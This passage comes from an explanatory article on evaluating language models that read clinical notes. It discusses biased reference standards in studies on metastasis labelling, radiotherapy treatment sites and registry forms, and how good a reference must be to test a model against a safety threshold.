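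The original comparison is biased towards the coders, as Passweg and colleagues acknowledge, because any mistake that both coders made was counted as the correct answer. The revised comparison is biased towards the model, because the oncologists reread only the reports on which the model had been marked wrong. If the original oncologist had wrongly overruled a coder and the model gave the same wrong answer, nobody reread the report, so the coder's correct answer still counted as an error.

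The original failure is the result to rely on for now, because Passweg and colleagues chose the margin and the method in advance. It means that the model was not shown to be within five points of the coders, which does not prove that it is worse by more than that. The review shows that the verdict depends on a few disputed labels. To settle it, the oncologists would also need to reread the reports on which either coder differed from the reference. They could skip reports on which both coders and the model gave the reference answer, because any error there would lower the coders' and the model's scores equally.

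The metastasis result is statistically firmer but less reassuring than it looks. Only 193 of the 2,634 labels were positive, so a model that never reported a metastasis would be 92.7% accurate, 5.7 points below the coders. The published precision and F1 scores imply that gpt-oss:120b missed about 49 of the 193 metastases, or 25%, while the coders missed about 9%. Even if all 16 labels that the oncologists changed were among those misses, the model would have missed 33 of the remaining 177. Passweg and colleagues describe the five-point margin as a threshold for deciding whether to develop a model further, not as a safety limit.

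### Radiotherapy treatment sites

*Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* used neither a vote nor any other reading of the notes as its main reference. Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, and two human observers each read 52 consultation notes and named the part of the body to be treated. The researchers compared their answers with the treatment that the patient later received, and gave half a point for a partly correct answer:

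| | Fully right | Partly right | Score with half points | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3** | 44 | 8 | 92.3% | 84.6% |
| **Medical physicist** | 43 | 9 | 91.3% | 82.7% |
| **Radiation oncologist** | 49 | 3 | 97.1% | 94.2% |

The half points hide serious mistakes. Both observers gave four of the model's eight partly correct answers the worst possible severity rating. In each of those four, the model added a site that the patient was not treated for.

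The model's one-point lead over the physicist comes from a single note and means little. The comparison with the oncologist is more informative, because the model failed on all three notes the oncologist got partly wrong and on five more that the oncologist got right. If the two were equally good, a five-to-none split in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence therefore leans towards the oncologist, but 52 notes are too few to be sure.

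The model and at least one observer both failed on four notes, though not always in the same way:

- On one, all three added the prostate to the correct sites.
- On another, all three left out the lymph nodes near a rectal tumour.
- On a third, the model and the physicist both added the same untreated site in the brain.
- On the fourth, all three gave different incomplete answers.

If the observers' shared answers had been the reference, the model would have been marked right on the first two notes. The treatment records exposed these shared errors, but they also reflected a decision made after the consultation. The first answer included the prostate because of what doctors knew at the consultation, and they changed the plan after a biopsy found no active disease there. Including the prostate was a reasonable reading of the note. Accepting it would raise all three scores by about one point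 without changing their order.

### Filling in registry forms

In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, another Meta model from 2024, fill in research forms from German notes on 100 prostate cancer patients. The study's majority vote combined five of the model's own answers. The reference standard consisted of routine entries that nurses and physicians had made in a research registry.

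For the ten test patients, a medical physicist checked the entries and corrected about 7.5% of them. This check is better evidence about the reference than a review of mismatches, because it did not depend on the model's answers. However, it rests on one person's judgment and very few patients.

The researchers used the other 90 patients' notes to develop the prompts and only spot-checked the entries for these patients. The model's answers matched the reference on 83.6% of fields for these patients and 83.8% for the test patients. Because the two references were not equally reliable, the similar scores do not establish that the prompts worked equally well on new patients. If 7.5% of the entries for the 90 patients were also wrong, the model's true error rate on them could be between 8.9% and 23.9%, according to the earlier limits.

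Nachbar and colleagues also examined 24 blank entries for the date of a patient's ECOG score, a rating of how well someone copes with daily life. The notes contained the date in 23 of these cases, so the reference was incomplete, but the model gave the right date in only 14 of those 23. A reader who credited the model with all 23 would overlook nine cases in which both the model and the reference were wrong.

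### How good the reference must be

To find which of two models is more accurate, careful adjudicators need to reread only the notes on which the models differ, because the notes on which they agree cannot affect which is ahead. If the models differ on 60 of 1,000 notes, rereading those 60 shows which did better on the whole set, even if the original vote was often wrong. A small lead may still be due to chance.

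Checking a model against a safety threshold requires a much better reference, because the model's actual error rate matters. Suppose a hospital will accept a model that is wrong on at most 5% of notes. If the reference is wrong on 3%, the earlier limits on the true error imply that only a measured error of 2% or less would guarantee that the model meets the threshold. If the reference is wrong on more than 5%, even a measured error of zero would not guarantee it. The evaluator would then have to reread a sample of the notes where the model and the reference agree, or build a better reference.

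The threshold should also apply to the error that causes harm. A hospital that cares about missed allergies should set a limit on the rate of those errors as well as on the overall error rate, and the evaluator needs a reference standard that includes the allergies that are hard to find.

An evaluator who wants to replace a reviewer with a model needs to compare the two against labels that neither helped to set, and also needs to know which mistakes the model shares with the remaining reviewers. Suppose two reviewers read every note, and a senior colleague correctly settles their disagreements. Each reviewer errs on 10% of notes. This includes the same 4% of notes, where both make mistakes at the end of long medication tables, and their other errors are independent. Both are wrong on about 4.4% of notes, and the senior colleague never sees those errors because the reviewers agree.

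Suppose a model replaces one of the two reviewers. It errs on 15% of notes, independently of the remaining reviewer, so both are wrong on only 1.5%. The final labels improve even though the model is less accurate than the person it replaced, but the senior colleague has to settle disagreements on 22% of notes instead of about 11%. The model would fail a noninferiority test of individual accuracy with a margin of less than five points.
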